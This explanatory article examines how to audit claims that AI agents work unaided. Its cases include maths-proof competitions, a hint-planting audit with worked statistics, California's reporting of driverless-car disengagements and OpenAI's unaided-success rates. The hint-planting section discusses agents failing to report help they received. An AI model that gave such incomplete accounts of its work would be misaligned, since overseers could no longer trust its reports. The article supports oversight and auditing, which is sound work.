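Five systems took part in the third round in October, again with 24 hours each and no human input. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and no problem went unsolved. Wrong answers now lost marks, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists a harness from Anthropic among the entrants and links to the prompts, code and logs.

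One entrant used Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. An outsider could test such a model entirely on their own machines, which would remove the remaining doubt about what happens on a company's servers. But this system was the weakest, with major errors in every answer. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom apply a similar design to unsolved problems. They selected 68 open Erdős problems and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem in a fixed, published harness, with Lean to check the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other models solved none. They were responding partly to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who had complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not" and that it was unclear how much mathematicians had guided the successful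 runs. Their design addresses both complaints, but they acknowledge that it can't show how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

An outsider who reruns an agent can check "our agent can prove lemmas like this unaided" much better than "our agent proved this lemma unaided". If the agent proves the lemma without finding the mathematician's published proof online, it didn't need her hint, but she may have given one anyway. If it fails, it may have been unlucky. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To check the second claim, the outsider needs the original transcript.

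### Planting known help

An auditor can also test whether the agent's reports are reliable. The method resembles the training scheme described earlier, but the hints must be new to both the agent and its developer. For example, an auditor could run an agent 200 times on problems like the lemma. In a random half of the runs, the auditor would give the agent a mathematician's hint partway through. At the end of every run, the auditor would ask the agent what help it had.

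| | Agent reports help | Agent reports no help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint planted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No hint | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The agent reports 60% of the hints. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs with hints, or 400. Of the agent's 65 reports of help, 60 (92%) are true.

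The 92% would hold in ordinary work only if people gave hints in half of all runs. With the same agent and a different share of hinted runs, the reports are worth more or less:

| Share of runs with a hint | Reports of help that are true | Reports of no help that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 4% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 79% |

If the mathematician helps in nearly every run, most of the agent's statements that it worked alone will be false. An auditor should therefore publish the 60% catch rate and the 5% false-alarm rate, so that readers can apply them to their own circumstances. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since five false alarms in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. When only a tenth of runs have hints, the share of the agent's reports of help that are true could be roughly 40% to 75%.

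The result also depends on what the auditor counts as a miss. As in the training scheme, a statement that mentions the mathematician's message but doesn't credit her with the substitution should count as one. The hints should vary in how much they help and how they reach the agent. Some runs should be long enough that the harness summarises the hint before the agent reports.

The audit would be harder for the agent to recognise if it used real projects and hints from mathematicians with different writing styles. The result applies only to the version of the agent and the harness that the auditor tested.

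Even after a good result, the operator can delete an accurate acknowledgement from the agent's report before publishing. To test the whole process, an auditor could ask several mathematicians to keep private, dated notes of what they contribute to a project, then compare the notes with the published statement. The people writing the statement would have to consent to the audit in general, but shouldn't know which projects it covers.

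### Counting interventions over many runs

Someone deciding whether an agent can run unattended needs to know how often people step in, and one transcript can't show that. California collected this kind of information about driverless cars for over a decade. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies testing them on public roads had to report every year, starting in 2014, how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern.

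The rules defined a *disengagement* as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For a car with no driver, it meant switching off the technology for the safety of the occupants or the public. Companies reported why each disengagement had occurred and how many miles the cars had driven autonomously.

"Safety required" leaves room for judgement, so a cautious driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. The reports also excluded simulations, private roads and driving in other states, so a company could do its hardest tests where it didn't have to count the failures. The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

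They also left out cars in commercial service under a deployment permit. Test vehicles covered about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the only company with a deployment permit according to the California State Assembly, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, just over half of them with passengers.

The definition also left out a kind of help that is particularly relevant to agents. A remote assistant can send a stuck car information or advice without driving it. The autonomous mode stays on, so this wouldn't have counted as a disengagement. The mathematician helped the agent in the same way when she suggested the substitution and let it carry on, so a count of takeovers alone would miss her contribution.

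California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and is phasing some of them in. Companies no longer have to report disengagements. They must instead report total miles and several kinds of event, including:

- system failures, including each time a test driver took over in response to one
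- immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely
- hard braking by test vehicles on faster roads, which means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

Immobilisations had become common, but the DMV had previously learned of them only from social media and news reports. The new definitions rely more on events that a company can measure and less on a driver's sense of danger. But the DMV wants to know whether the cars are safe, which isn't quite the same as whether they drive alone. The data may no longer include cases where a driver takes over out of caution when nothing has failed.

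For agents, a program could count every restart, every human edit and every human message sent after a run starts. But it would count "keep going" and the key substitution the same way, so the auditor would also need people to classify a random sample of the messages.

OpenAI uses a simpler measure for its own research tasks, the share that agents complete with no human intervention. It published new estimates in November, and EconoTimes reports that the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

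"Unaided" here means nobody intervened while the agent worked. A researcher still chose and described the task, and people had built the tools. EconoTimes's report leaves unclear whether answering an agent's question or approving a command counted as an intervention.

OpenAI's September report clarifies some of the method, though the company has since updated it. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain, a published rate of 46% could mean anywhere from 37% to 57% of all tasks.

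OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. For August to mid-October, it estimated that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of the work, the overall rate of unaided success would rise from 41% to 57% even though the agents had not improved at either.

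Unaided success rates are easy to misread. According to the summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, agents failed 75% of the serving tasks, but they may have completed some of those tasks after a person helped.

An outside auditor could check the 46% to within about 5 percentage points by reading a random sample of 400 sessions, as long as the auditor could see the full sessions and decide independently what counted as an intervention. OpenAI has proposed requiring AI companies to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If unaided rates become one of those indicators, companies will need a common definition, or their rates will be no easier to compare than California's disengagement figures.

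### Which check suits whom

A journal should usually compare the statement with the transcript, because it has to judge one result at a time and rarely has the money to rerun a long project. It could require authors to deposit the full logs, with a fingerprint from the start of each run, and then have someone inspect an unannounced random sample of papers. If a paper's main claim is that an agent can work alone, the journal should also ask that an outsider run the agent.

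A company is in a good position to plant hints, since it can run its agents hundreds of times and control what they receive. It should do this before customers rely on the agents' reports, and ideally let an outsider write the hints. These results would not be enough for a public claim that the company's newest model works unaided. For that, it should let an outside group run the model on problems the company hasn't seen, under a confidentiality agreement if the model is unreleased.

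Counting interventions suits a regulator best, because a regulator needs comparable figures from many companies and can compel them to use the same definitions. It also needs the power to inspect the logs behind the counts, and penalties it is willing to use. Under California's old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did. It can now also limit the size of a fleet or the hours and places where it operates. A regulator of agents could similarly start by ordering a company to correct a misleading statement, and could require an outside test before the company advertises an agent as autonomous again.
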